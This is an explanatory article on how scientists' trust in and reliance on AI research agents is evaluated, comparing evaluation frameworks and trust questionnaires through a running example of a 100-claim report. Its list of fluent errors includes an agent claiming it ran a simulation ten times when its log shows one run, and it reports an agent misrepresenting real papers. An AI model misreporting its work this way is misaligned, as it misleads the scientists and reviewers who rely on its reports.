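# Scientists' trust in AI-generated results: how human-AI collaboration is evaluated and what the evaluations miss

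## What it means to trust an AI-generated result

An AI-generated result is a claim, analysis, proof, summary or hypothesis produced wholly or mainly by an AI system and offered as a contribution to research. Scientists now receive many such results, and some are wrong. To evaluate scientists' trust is to check whether they accept the correct results and reject the wrong ones, and whether they do so for good reasons.

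Suppose a scientist gives a question to an AI research agent, a system that carries out many research steps on its own. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls this an agentic scientific system. It may search the literature, write and run code, analyse the output and prepare a report, all without doing laboratory work. An AI assistant, by contrast, supports single activities under close human direction. The agent returns a report with 100 claims, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, all written in the same clear, confident prose. The scientist wants to base her next paper on the report, so she must decide claim by claim what to use.

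The numbers are invented, and they make the problem look simpler than it is. A working scientist doesn't know how many claims are wrong, let alone which ones.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The ground truth is the list of which 80 claims are right and which 20 are wrong. Evaluators score the scientist's judgements against this independent record, which she does not have.

Trust is the scientist's attitude toward the agent, meaning how far she expects it to help her reach her goal when she cannot be sure that it will. Evaluators usually measure this with a questionnaire. Reliance is what she does with each claim, such as accepting, revising or rejecting it. She over-relies on the agent if she accepts a wrong claim and under-relies on it if she rejects a right one. Calibration is how closely her trust matches how often the agent is right. If about 80 of the 100 claims are right and she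 expects about 80 to hold up, her trust is well calibrated.

A scientist can have the right amount of trust and still make the wrong decisions. The table shows this by comparing three scientists who receive the same report.

| What the scientist does | Claims she expects to be right | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected | Wrong claims rejected | Correct decisions |
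|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 claims at random | 80 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Checks every claim | 50 | 76 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 94 |

The scientist who accepts everything has high trust but poor reliance, because all 20 errors go into her paper. The one who checks every claim has low trust, lower than the agent deserves, but her reliance is the best of the three because only 2 of the 78 claims she accepts are wrong. Her low trust still makes her put effort into checking claims she could have accepted on less evidence, and if it fell further, she might stop using the agent and lose 80 correct claims.

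The scientist who accepts 80 claims at random makes the fewest correct decisions on average, even though her trust matches the agent's accuracy exactly, because she knows how many claims are wrong but not which ones. The same problem arises if evaluators ask for her confidence in each claim separately and she answers "80%" a hundred times. She is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the claims are right, but her answers don't help the evaluators tell the good claims from the bad ones.

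Appropriate reliance therefore means accepting correct results and rejecting incorrect ones because one can tell them apart. A high count of correct decisions is not enough. Suppose the agent improves and 95 of its 100 claims are right. The scientist who accepts everything now makes 95 correct decisions, one more than the diligent checker made with the old report, but the gain comes entirely from the agent, and she has learned nothing about how to spot an error. Measures of reliance have to separate her skill from the agent's accuracy. They also have to account for the two kinds of mistake, which are seldom equally serious. A wrong claim in a published paper may lead to a retraction, while leaving out a right claim may only mean missing a shortcut.

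### Fluent errors

The 20 wrong claims are hard to find because they look like the other 80. A fluent error is a wrong result stated clearly, confidently and in expert-sounding language, so its presentation gives no sign of the fault. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related term, scientific confabulation, for fluent and plausible scientific text that is factually incorrect. One of its examples is the statement that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration, when respiration breaks glucose down. Wang and colleagues built a test set of such errors by taking good answers from a science forum and either reversing a statement or swapping a term, for instance "RNA" for "DNA". These small changes are enough to make an answer wrong. They found that automatic measures of similarity in meaning gave scores above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, to plausible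 text that reversed the facts.

A biologist would catch the mitochondria sentence immediately because it contradicts something every biologist knows. That kind of expertise helps less with the following four errors, any of which could be among the 20 in the agent's report.

- **A citation that does not support its claim.** The report states that a drug slows memory loss in patients and cites a paper. The paper exists, and its authors, journal and year are correct. It describes an experiment in mice.
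- **An analysis with a hidden data fault.** The report finds that a treatment lowers the concentration of a protein by 20%. The measuring instrument records a zero whenever a reading fails. Both groups have 50 samples and a true average of 10 units, but 10 readings failed in the treated group and none in the other. The agent averaged the zeros in, so the treated group comes out at (40 × 10 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 8 units.
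- **A proof that skips its hardest step.** The report proves a bound for every dimension n, with a constant that supposedly stays the same as n grows. Three pages of correct algebra treat a fixed n. One line then says that a standard argument makes the constant independent of n. That independence was the whole difficulty of the problem, and no standard argument for it exists.
- **An experiment described but never run.** The report says that the agent repeated a simulation with ten different random starting points and got the same answer each time. The computer's log contains one run.

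Each of these sentences is plausible on its own. Many drugs slow memory loss in some trial, and many simulations are stable. The fault is in how the sentence relates to something outside it: the cited paper, the raw data, the missing argument, or the log. Even an expert who reads only the report will have trouble finding the fault, and for the citation and the simulation she has almost no chance unless she opens the paper or the log. The proof is a partial exception because the gap is there on the page, and a specialist who knows where the difficulty lies may find it immediately.

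The citation error also shows how better tools can leave errors that are harder to detect. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind that searches the web to verify its references. According to the researchers, this greatly reduced obvious fabrications such as invented titles and author names. The agent still sometimes misrepresented the contents of real papers. A reader can expose an invented title in seconds with a search engine, but has to read the paper to find a misrepresented theorem, which most readers of a reference list will not do.

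### Why good writing is weaker evidence than it was

Scientists have long used the quality of writing as a rough guide to the quality of work. This made some sense, because describing a method precisely takes time and requires knowing what happened. People who mislabel their axes and garble their references are also more likely to have been careless with their data. Good writing was useful evidence but never strong evidence, since well-written papers can also contain honest mistakes or fraud.

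How useful good writing is as a sign that a human author's claim is right depends on how much more often right claims are well written than wrong ones. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that 80% of the right claims and 50% of the wrong ones are well written. (These percentages are made up for illustration.) Then 64 right claims and 10 wrong ones are well written, so a well-written claim has about an 86% chance of being right (64 in 74). A badly written claim has about a 62% chance (16 in 26). A reader with limited time would do well to check the badly written claims first.

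Every claim in the agent's report is well written, and 80 in 100 are right. The reader would have started from that same figure, so the quality of the writing doesn't help them decide which claims to check first. A system that has learned to write like an expert can easily do so whether or not the work it describes took place. Real agents may be less uniform than this example, and a vague phrase at the crucial point of a proof can still be a warning. But a reader who finds a tidy methods section reassuring, out of habit from reading human papers, is probably giving the tidiness too much weight.

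The same weakening affects papers by people, because a careless author can now have a model polish the text. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) lists current worries about AI, including that it may speed up the production of low-quality research that only looks scientific.

Some agents provide a different kind of evidence, a record of how they reached their results. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who had early access to Anthropic's research agent Claude Science and used it mainly for literature reviews. Lecoq valued its record of how it had derived each fact. The reviews still contained occasional mistakes, and the researchers had to check them carefully. Such a record makes checking easier, but only for scientists who read it.

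### How widely scientists use AI, and for what

These questions matter more because many scientists already use AI. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, nearly half of more than 600 scientists said they used some form of AI every day. They reported saving just under seven hours a week on average, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, though they include students and engineers as well as scientists.

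The most detailed account of the tasks scientists use AI for is *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, puts reading and learning at 28% and writing and communication at 27%. It adds that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages. More than a quarter used AI to assess manuscripts for others, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a report in the Chinese science press.

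These scientists were postdoctoral researchers and faculty members who had applied for free access to OpenAI's models, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, so they were already keen on AI. The separate opinion survey reached only 251 of them. An automatic tool sorted the messages by task. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages, so nobody could check the sorting. The shares are a poor guide to scientists in general, though they are a fair guide to what willing users do with ChatGPT.

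The survey's most quoted number is that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that they were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers measure expectation, which is close to trust, but not whether they can tell a right result from a wrong one. About 45% of this small group also said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value.

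Liao and colleagues come closer to measuring reliance by counting follow-ups. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed greater expertise. This is somewhat encouraging, but a scientist who accepts an answer without checking it and one who checks it elsewhere and finds it false both send no further message, so they look the same in the message logs.

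Changes in how teams work may also reduce the number of people who could notice an error before a paper reaches a referee. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied the contribution statements of 117,211 articles in the journal PLOS ONE. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, fewer co-authors took part in each task than expected from the earlier trend, and their contributions overlapped less, mainly in newly formed teams. The timing does not prove that language models caused the change.

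### The steps of an evaluation

To find out whether the scientist with the 100 claims trusts her agent for good reason, evaluators have to choose their measures before they build the test, because the measures determine what they need to record.

1. Choose an evaluation framework, a scheme that says which aspects of human-AI work to assess and which measures to use for each.
2. Ask scientists how much they trust the output.
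3. Measure reliance, by counting which right and wrong results they accept and reject.
4. Measure joint performance, by comparing the scientist and the AI together with each of them alone.
5. Establish the ground truth, which in research can be as hard as the research itself.
6. Build a test set that contains convincing errors, including planted errors, which are known mistakes that the evaluators insert to see whether anyone finds them.
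7. Observe how scientists check: what they open, what they rerun and what they skip.
8. Decide how far the findings apply to scientists, tasks and AI systems outside the test.

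## Choosing an evaluation framework

Several research groups have published frameworks for evaluating human-AI work, mostly for hospitals, factories or offices, so evaluators in science have to adapt them.

*Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), by Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues at Harokopio University of Athens, proposes one of the broadest frameworks. The group reviewed how earlier studies had assessed human-AI collaboration in fields from medicine to marketing and found the methods fragmented. Their framework is meant to suit any field, and they revised it in 2025.

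### Modes, factors and metrics

The framework sorts human-AI work into three modes by who makes the decisions. In the AI-centric mode, the AI leads and people rarely intervene. In the human-centric mode, people keep the authority to decide and use the AI as a tool for tasks such as repetitive or data-heavy work. In the symbiotic mode, people and AI share decisions and exchange feedback. One example is a system trained to pass a case to a person when it is likely to get it wrong.

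Evaluators can measure three factors. Goals are what the person and the AI are trying to achieve, individually and together. Interaction is how they communicate, and task allocation is how they divide the work. Each factor has subfactors with their own metrics, about thirty in all, and some metrics appear more than once.

| Factor | Subfactor | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Individual goals | Learning curve, prediction accuracy, teaching efficiency |
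| Goals | Collective goals | Overall system accuracy, objective fulfilment rate |
| Interaction | Communication methods | Clarity of communication, ease of use |
| Interaction | Feedback mechanisms | Frequency, quality and impact of feedback |
| Interaction | Adaptability | Adaptability score, strategy adaptation effectiveness |
| Interaction | Trust and safety | Trust score, confidence, safety incidents, error reduction rate |
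| Task allocation | Complementarity | Query efficiency, expertise utilisation |
| Task allocation | Flexibility | Dynamic task allocation, adaptability score |
| Task allocation | Efficiency | Model improvement rate, resource utilisation, learning curve |
| Task allocation | Responsiveness | Response time, real-time performance |
| Task allocation | Collaborative decision making | Impact of corrections, decision effectiveness |
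| Task allocation | Continuous learning | Knowledge retention, model improvement rate, learning curve |
| Task allocation | Mutual support | Task completion time, error reduction rate, confidence |
| Task allocation | Robustness | Adversarial robustness, system reliability |

Most of the metrics are simple ratios or differences. The trust score is the users' ratings as a percentage of the highest possible rating. Task completion time is the time a task takes without AI minus the time it takes with AI. Decision effectiveness is the percentage of decisions that succeed.

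Many of the other metrics assume an AI that learns from its user. Teaching efficiency, for example, is the improvement in the AI's performance divided by the time a person spent teaching it. Such metrics suit active learning, in which a system asks people for help with the cases it is least certain about. *Hybrid Human-AI Decision Support for Enhanced Human Empowerment in Dynamic Situations*, a progress report on the EU's research portal CORDIS, describes active learning as a central part of HumAIne, the EU project that funded the framework. A scientist who sends a question to a commercial research agent usually can't retrain it, so these metrics have little to measure.

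Thirty metrics are too many to use at once, so the framework includes a decision tree for choosing among them. Evaluators pick the mode of collaboration, and the tree gives two questions for that mode, each with its own metrics. The 2024 version of *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* lists the questions and their metrics.

| Mode | Question | Metrics the tree selects |
|---|---|---|
| AI-centric | Does the AI decide efficiently on its own? | Learning curve, model improvement rate, query efficiency, resource utilisation, response time, real-time performance, objective fulfilment rate |
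| AI-centric | Does it cope with uncertainty? | System accuracy, prediction accuracy, error reduction rate, feedback impact |
| Human-centric | Is its communication clear and usable? | Clarity of communication, ease of use, user satisfaction, frequency of feedback |
| Human-centric | Does it support people's tasks? | Teaching efficiency, error reduction rate, confidence, task completion time |
| Symbiotic | Does it adapt to feedback? | Adaptability score, strategy adaptation effectiveness, feedback quality, feedback impact |
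| Symbiotic | Does the division of tasks use the strengths of both? | Dynamic task allocation, query efficiency, expertise utilisation, knowledge retention, model improvement rate, decision effectiveness |

Evaluators can then combine the selected metrics into a weighted average as an overall score. Fragiadakis and colleagues leave the weights to future research. They suggest only that accuracy might count for more in the AI-centric mode, and that ease of use and trust might count for more in the human-centric mode.

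### The tree applied to the 100 claims

The human-centric mode fits the scientist with the agent's 100 claims better than the AI-centric mode, though the choice isn't obvious. The evaluation is about her decisions to accept or reject claims, and she makes those herself. The agent did produce the report on its own, which sounds AI-centric, but most AI-centric metrics describe only the agent. For example, its prediction accuracy is 80% whatever the scientist does with the report.

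Suppose she reads quickly and accepts 78 of the 80 right claims and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The next table compares her with the careful scientist described earlier, who checked every claim and accepted 76 right ones and 2 wrong ones. It covers the eight human-centric metrics above and two more, trust score and safety incidents, which *When One in a Million Matters* (Biłyk, 2026) lists for the same mode. The ratings, feedback counts and hours are invented to reflect what one might expect from someone who notices few errors and someone who notices many.

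| Metric | How evaluators obtain it | Quick reader | Careful scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of communication | Users rate how understandable the output is | 90% | 90% |
| Ease of use | Questionnaire | 90% | 70% |
| User satisfaction | Questionnaire | 90% | 65% |
| Frequency of feedback | Count of comments to the agent | 3 | 25 |
| Teaching efficiency | Agent's improvement per hour of teaching | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure |
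| Error reduction rate | Share of the agent's errors that the scientist removes | 20% | 90% |
| Confidence | Questionnaire on trust in the agent's claims | 86% | 57% |
| Task completion time | Hours saved by using the agent | 40 | 15 |
| Trust score | Trust rating, here 6 or 4 out of 7 | 86% | 57% |
| Safety incidents | Count of problems encountered | 0 | 0, or 18 |

The careful scientist clearly scores better only on the error reduction rate. The quick reader reports more trust and saves more time. The quick reader also has no recorded incidents, because evaluators can't count errors that nobody has noticed. If they log every discovered error as an incident, the careful scientist's tool seems more dangerous than the quick reader's.

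The error reduction rate does better because it depends on which claims are correct. The quick reader removed 4 of the agent's 20 errors, and the careful scientist removed 18. But the rate doesn't count correct claims that a scientist rejects, so someone who rejected the whole report would score 100%.

Fragiadakis and colleagues define error reduction in two ways, as the fall in the AI's errors after a person steps in and as the fall in a person's errors with the AI's help. The second definition can make a researcher who reads quickly look successful. If she made 16 errors with the agent but would have made 24 in a similar paper without it, that counts as a 33% reduction.

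Two metrics elsewhere in the framework come closer to measuring whether scientists accept right claims and reject wrong ones. One is decision effectiveness, on the symbiotic branch. If each acceptance or rejection counts as a decision, the quick reader scores 82% (78 right claims accepted and 4 wrong ones rejected) and the careful scientist 94%. This ranks the two correctly, but the metric doesn't distinguish accepting a wrong claim from rejecting a right one, and a scientist who accepted every claim without reading it would still score 80%.

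The other is impact of corrections, the change in accuracy after a person intervenes. Initially, 80% of the agent's claims are right. Of the 94 claims the quick reader accepts, 78 are right (83%), a gain of 3 percentage points. Of the 78 the careful scientist accepts, 76 are right (97%), a gain of 17 points. The 2024 text doesn't list this metric on any branch of the tree.

The framework has no metric that separately counts correct claims accepted, incorrect claims accepted, correct claims rejected and incorrect claims rejected, so evaluators who follow the tree might never collect these counts.

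Clarity of communication and the trust score would probably both rise if developers improved the agent's prose but left its 20 errors in place. Users would find the report easier to understand even where it was wrong, such as where it said that a drug slows memory loss in patients but cited an experiment in mice. The trust score would fall only if the scientist discovered errors, which the better prose doesn't help her do. Clear writing is still worth having, since a precise claim is easier to check than a vague one. But evaluators who took these two scores as evidence of warranted trust would be rewarding developers for improving the prose without correcting the errors.

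An overall score can hide the problem. Suppose it combines four metrics from the table, with weights of 30% each for clarity, ease of use and trust score, and 10% for error reduction rate. The quick reader then scores 82 and the careful scientist 74. With equal weights, the quick reader scores 72 and the careful scientist 77. Until someone validates a set of weights, the ranking depends on the evaluators' own preferences.

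Fragiadakis and colleagues acknowledge that they left out behavioural factors. They consider these crucial for understanding trust, but studying them takes methods from psychology and other social sciences that were beyond the scope of their work. Accepting a claim is a behaviour, so evaluating reliance takes more than their framework was designed to provide.

### Attempts to use the framework

In the 2025 revision, Fragiadakis and colleagues state that nobody had yet applied the framework in a real-world setting. They planned to build it into software and try it in several industries. CORDIS reports that by March 2025 HumAIne had carried out a first validation of six pilot projects, in areas including manufacturing, healthcare and energy. The report describes the pilots as tests of HumAIne's software platform and doesn't mention the framework.

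Biłyk's study seems to be the closest thing to a later application, but in July 2026 it was still a plan. Biłyk intends to interview 10 to 12 neurologists about their work with a conversational assistant that suggests diagnoses for rare neuromuscular diseases. The preparation already shows how hard it is to turn the metrics into measurements.

Biłyk checked which of the ten human-centric metrics could be measured with the app's data. Feedback frequency was unreliable because the app gives physicians no way to report an error. The count of corrections missed those physicians made outside the app. Teaching efficiency needed a new definition because the assistant uses what a physician enters only until the conversation ends. Biłyk concluded that interviews were needed to interpret all ten metrics, even the measurable ones.

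Evaluators of a research agent would run into the same difficulties. For example, a scientist might open the cited paper in her browser, see that the subjects were mice, and delete the claim from her draft. An evaluation should record these steps, but they don't appear in the agent's log.

### Frameworks built differently

Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose an evaluation framework, *MDEF-AI*, for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians diagnoses, warnings or treatment advice. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", which score a person and an AI as one unit. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) discuss that proposal and make a similar one in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is closer to research work. It scores the hypotheses that AI systems submit, alone or in teams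 with simulated humans.

| Framework | Unit of analysis | Treatment of trust | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragiadakis and colleagues | A human-AI system in one of three modes | A questionnaire score | No real-world use as of the 2025 revision |
| Karraz and Shahin | The path from a system's design to a patient's safety | A match or mismatch with the system's reliability | A review of 52 publications; validation still to come |
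| Kulveit and colleagues (team evaluation) | The person and the AI as a team | "Trust calibration", one of 13 proposed metrics | Argument, with findings borrowed from other studies |
| *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* | A submitted hypothesis and the record of the teamwork behind it | Simulated humans have no trust to measure | Comparisons of teams with simulated humans |

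MDEF-AI is the most useful framework for explaining why people trust a wrong output. Its core is a chain of five parts: the system's characteristics, the interaction with it, the clinician's thinking and behaviour, the quality of the decision, and the patient's safety. Conditions such as the clinician's characteristics and the organisation affect every case, and feedback loops allow trust to change with experience. Evaluators who applied the chain to the quick reader would have to ask what happened between the agent's report and the 16 errors in her paper, a question that a table of metrics doesn't prompt. She may have been short of time, or the agent's last five reports may have proved correct.

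Karraz and Shahin also describe what they call AI Omission Trust, the tendency to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. They imagine a program that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. A hospital can make blind acceptance less likely by requiring radiologists to record their own opinion before they see what the program has flagged. But the rule doesn't apply when the program flags nothing, and a radiologist may look less closely at a scan with a nodule the program missed. If so, the hospital will record the missed nodule as a human error that didn't involve the AI.

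This is a hypothesis, but it applies easily to the protein measurements described earlier, where failed readings appeared as zeros and the agent's report contained no warning about them. A scientist who knows that the agent often reports data problems might take its silence to mean that the data were clean. Trust questionnaires usually cover what a system says, so evaluators who want to study this effect would need to include faults that the agent doesn't report.

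The last step, measuring outcomes, is harder to transfer from medicine to science. Hospitals keep records of what happens to patients, but a wrong scientific claim can remain in the literature for years before anyone tries to build on it.

Centaur evaluations avoid some of this by judging the finished work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest randomised experiments to measure how much each input to the partnership contributes, and standing competitions with public leaderboards. In the running example, evaluators would score the scientist's paper. The quick reader's paper contains 78 right claims and 16 wrong ones, and the careful scientist's contains 76 and 2. The quick reader wins by 78 to 76 if only right claims count, but the careful scientist wins by 74 to 62 if evaluators subtract a point for each wrong claim. Evaluators therefore have to decide how heavily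 to penalise errors, preferably before they see the results.

Kulveit and colleagues want evaluations of human-AI teams to measure more than the team's output. Their 13 metrics include learning, mental effort, a sense of control and recovery from mistakes. They describe trust calibration as appropriate reliance, although the two can differ, as they did for the scientist who accepted 80 claims at random. Their argument for testing people and AI together is stronger than their list of metrics. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI as accurate as possible could make the team perform worse, because people found the more complex system harder to predict.

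*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* measures the quality of the hypothesis separately from the quality of the teamwork. Its measures of teamwork include the number of actions taken by simulated humans, the number of messages, and how evenly the participants share the initiative. Separating the two makes sense for research, because a team can reach a correct answer through careless work. The main weakness is the use of simulated humans. Kulveit and colleagues accept them for quick early trials but warn that they probably understate the biases, fatigue and variety of real users, which are the main reasons a scientist might accept a fluently written error.

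Evaluators in science could borrow the rescue rate from *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of people and AI agents. The rescue rate is the share of tasks that an AI fails alone but that succeed once a person takes part. If catching a wrong claim counts as a rescue, the quick reader rescues 4 of 20 and the careful scientist rescues 18. Like the error reduction rate, the rescue rate doesn't count the correct claims that each of them rejected.

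*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) offers the clearest way to analyse acceptance and correctness together. It starts with a single yes-or-no decision, described by four variables: the truth (X), the person's own judgement (H), the AI's output (A) and the final decision (F). Because H, A and F can each be right or wrong, every decision falls into one of eight groups.

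Suppose the quick reader had correctly doubted 5 of the 16 wrong claims before she saw the report, and had already believed the other 11. She then gave up a correct view on the 5 (H right, A and F wrong), while on the 11 the report only confirmed her mistake (H, A and F all wrong). An evaluator who wants to reduce over-reliance would treat these two groups differently, but could not distinguish them using a trust score.

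H is often missing in research because a scientist tends to consult an agent on questions where she has no view of her own. Forming a view on each of 100 claims could take her weeks. The yes-or-no format also doesn't easily accommodate claims that she revises.

Two other recent proposals prioritise behaviour over attitude. *From Accuracy to Readiness* divides its metrics into outcomes, reliance behaviour, safety signals and learning over time, and draws them from interaction records. Campagner et al. (2026) examine how an AI influences decisions and whether those decisions improve, not just how often people agree with it.

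### The case for breadth

Experience in medicine suggests that evaluators need a broad framework as well as the four counts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. Fifty-four of the studies did not directly compare people working alone with people working with AI. Fifty-seven measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-reports. Although 121 of the 140 reported positive findings, the outcomes differed so much that Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an overall success rate, and shared measures would have made the findings far more useful.

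Broad frameworks also cover factors that accuracy doesn't measure. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) recommends combining measures of the person, the machine and the team, including workload, which researchers often assess with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The careful scientist made 94 correct decisions, but if she needed 25 more hours than the quick reader, she may not be able to work that way on every report. Roles also matter, because each of five authors may assume that somebody else has opened the cited papers.

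The main criticism is that the framework lists metrics without validating them. To validate a metric, researchers have to show that it gives consistent results and that it changes with the thing it is named after. The framework also leaves the meaning of some metrics unclear. Fragiadakis and colleagues define confidence in one place as users' trust in the AI's recommendations, measured with a questionnaire, and elsewhere give a formula for the share of the AI's high-confidence predictions that are correct. If the agent states all 100 claims with high confidence, the quick reader's "confidence" is 86% by the questionnaire and 80% by the formula. Two laboratories following the framework could therefore each report a different quantity as "confidence" and wrongly treat the results as comparable.

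Better instruments exist, but they take more effort to use. Kulveit and colleagues point out that researchers already have validated measures of trust and mental effort, which require surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud. These are hard to use on a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous submissions. Log data are easier to collect, but researchers first have to show that a given signal in the log measures what they think it measures. For now, the broad frameworks are more useful as checklists for planning a study than as ways to produce a score.

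### Criteria for choosing

Evaluators can test a framework before recruiting anyone by calculating every metric for a few hypothetical scientists, such as one who accepts every AI result, one who rejects every result, one who reads quickly and one who reads carefully. A metric that ranks the careful scientist below the others doesn't measure appropriate reliance, though it may still be worth collecting. Evaluators can then repeat the calculations with AI results that are better written but contain the same errors. If a score improves, it partly measures the quality of the writing.

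A framework that passes should also meet some practical conditions:

- For every claim, it records what the scientist did and whether the claim was right, so that the two kinds of mistake stay separate.
- Each metric has one definition and one formula.
- Someone has tested the measures on people doing similar work, or the evaluators have time for a pilot study.
- The evaluators can collect the data, including checks that scientists make outside the agent.
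- It reports the metrics separately. If it needs an overall score, the evaluators fix and justify the weights before they see any results.

None of the frameworks above clearly meets all of these conditions for research work, so evaluators will probably have to combine them. For the scientist with the 100 claims, a sensible core is the four counts of right and wrong claims accepted and rejected. For a small sample of claims, she could also write down her own view before reading the report, which would supply the missing H without too much extra work. The time and workload measures from the broad frameworks are worth adding, and MDEF-AI's question about silent failures can guide the choice of test cases. A trust questionnaire also belongs in the study, as long as its result is not averaged with the other measures.

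## Asking scientists how much they trust the output

Most researchers who study trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications use one. Questionnaires are cheap, and because trust is an attitude, asking people about it is a sensible way to start. The scientist with the 100 claims could complete one in a couple of minutes, but it is less clear what evaluators would learn from her answers about the 20 claims that are wrong.

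### How the standard scale works

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire, designed for automated systems in general. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and based 12 statements on the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

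Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two were almost perfectly opposed in their original data, with a correlation of about −0.95. Researchers who follow them subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 ratings. Others report separate averages for trust and distrust.

The choice can change what evaluators learn. Suppose an experienced user trusts the agent's algebra but has caught it misdescribing papers, so she gives every trust and distrust statement a 5. A newcomer has little reason to trust or distrust the agent, so he gives each trust statement a 3 and averages 2.2 on the distrust statements.

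| Respondent | Trust average | Distrust average | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced user | 5 | 5 | (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.2 |
| Newcomer | 3 | 2.2 | (7 × 3 + 5 × 5.8) / 12 = 4.2 |

The single scores are identical, although the experienced user needs better citations and the newcomer needs more practice with the agent.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 US residents. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system performing well and the other badly. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, clearly weaker than in 2000, and a statistical model with two attitudes fitted the answers better than a model with one. Scharowski and colleagues advise against the single score. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of statements but still averaged all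 12 because the answers were closely related. Both teams mention that the two groups may instead arise because people respond differently to negatively worded statements on any topic. Reporting two averages seems safer, since readers can still calculate the single score from them.

### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For k items with an average correlation of r, the standardised version is

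alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.57 give an alpha of 0.94, the value McGrath and colleagues found for the full scale. Three items with the same average correlation would give only 0.80, so a high alpha partly reflects the length of the questionnaire. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust, because twelve questions about how much someone enjoys the agent's prose might score just as high.

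Researchers can test validity by checking whether trust scores fall when a system performs badly. Scharowski and colleagues found an average trust score of 4.57 for a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly and 2.00 for one that got them wrong. McGrath and colleagues had people read about an assistant that recommends phone plans. Average trust was 5.03 when its last recommendation had been good and 3.38 when the recommended plan had turned out to have poor reception and too little data.

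So a scale written for automation can detect differences between AI systems. But the failures in these studies were hard to miss. The bad chatbot stated that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5000, and the people who read about the phone plan learned exactly what was wrong with it. Neither study tested whether trust falls when errors look like correct answers, and it probably doesn't among people who miss the errors.

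The wording also causes problems when applied to generative AI. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, doubt that people who receive health advice from an AI can meaningfully judge whether it "behaves in an underhanded manner", as one of the 12 statements requires. They also argue that most scales confuse trust with perceived trustworthiness. Perceived trustworthiness is an opinion about the system's qualities, and someone with a low opinion of a system may still follow its advice.

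Researchers often adapt the statements, for instance replacing "the system" with "the AI". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the questionnaires they use. Even small changes can affect the answers, and researchers rarely check whether the altered scale still works.

### Shorter scales and single questions

Rating 12 statements for each of 100 claims would take 1,200 answers. McGrath and colleagues cut the 12-statement scale to three: the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, the assistant is reliable, and the respondent can trust it. In their test, the short scale separated good and bad assistants slightly better than the full one. Good assistants averaged 5.22 and bad ones 2.66 on the short scale, compared with 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale.

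All three statements express trust, so the short scale gives no separate measure of distrust. The experienced user would score 5 and be indistinguishable from an ordinary satisfied user. The statements also mean nearly the same thing. Their alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so the second and third answers add little to the first.

Kopka and colleagues kept both attitudes in their ten-item scale and its four-item short form. The items refer to one piece of health advice. They tested the scale on 385 people in the UK, who each read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The participants then saw an AI's advice and chose again. Scores on this scale were more strongly associated with following the advice than scores on general trust scales. The participants were not scientists, but asking about one piece of advice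 should also suit research, where an agent can be right about one claim and wrong about the next.

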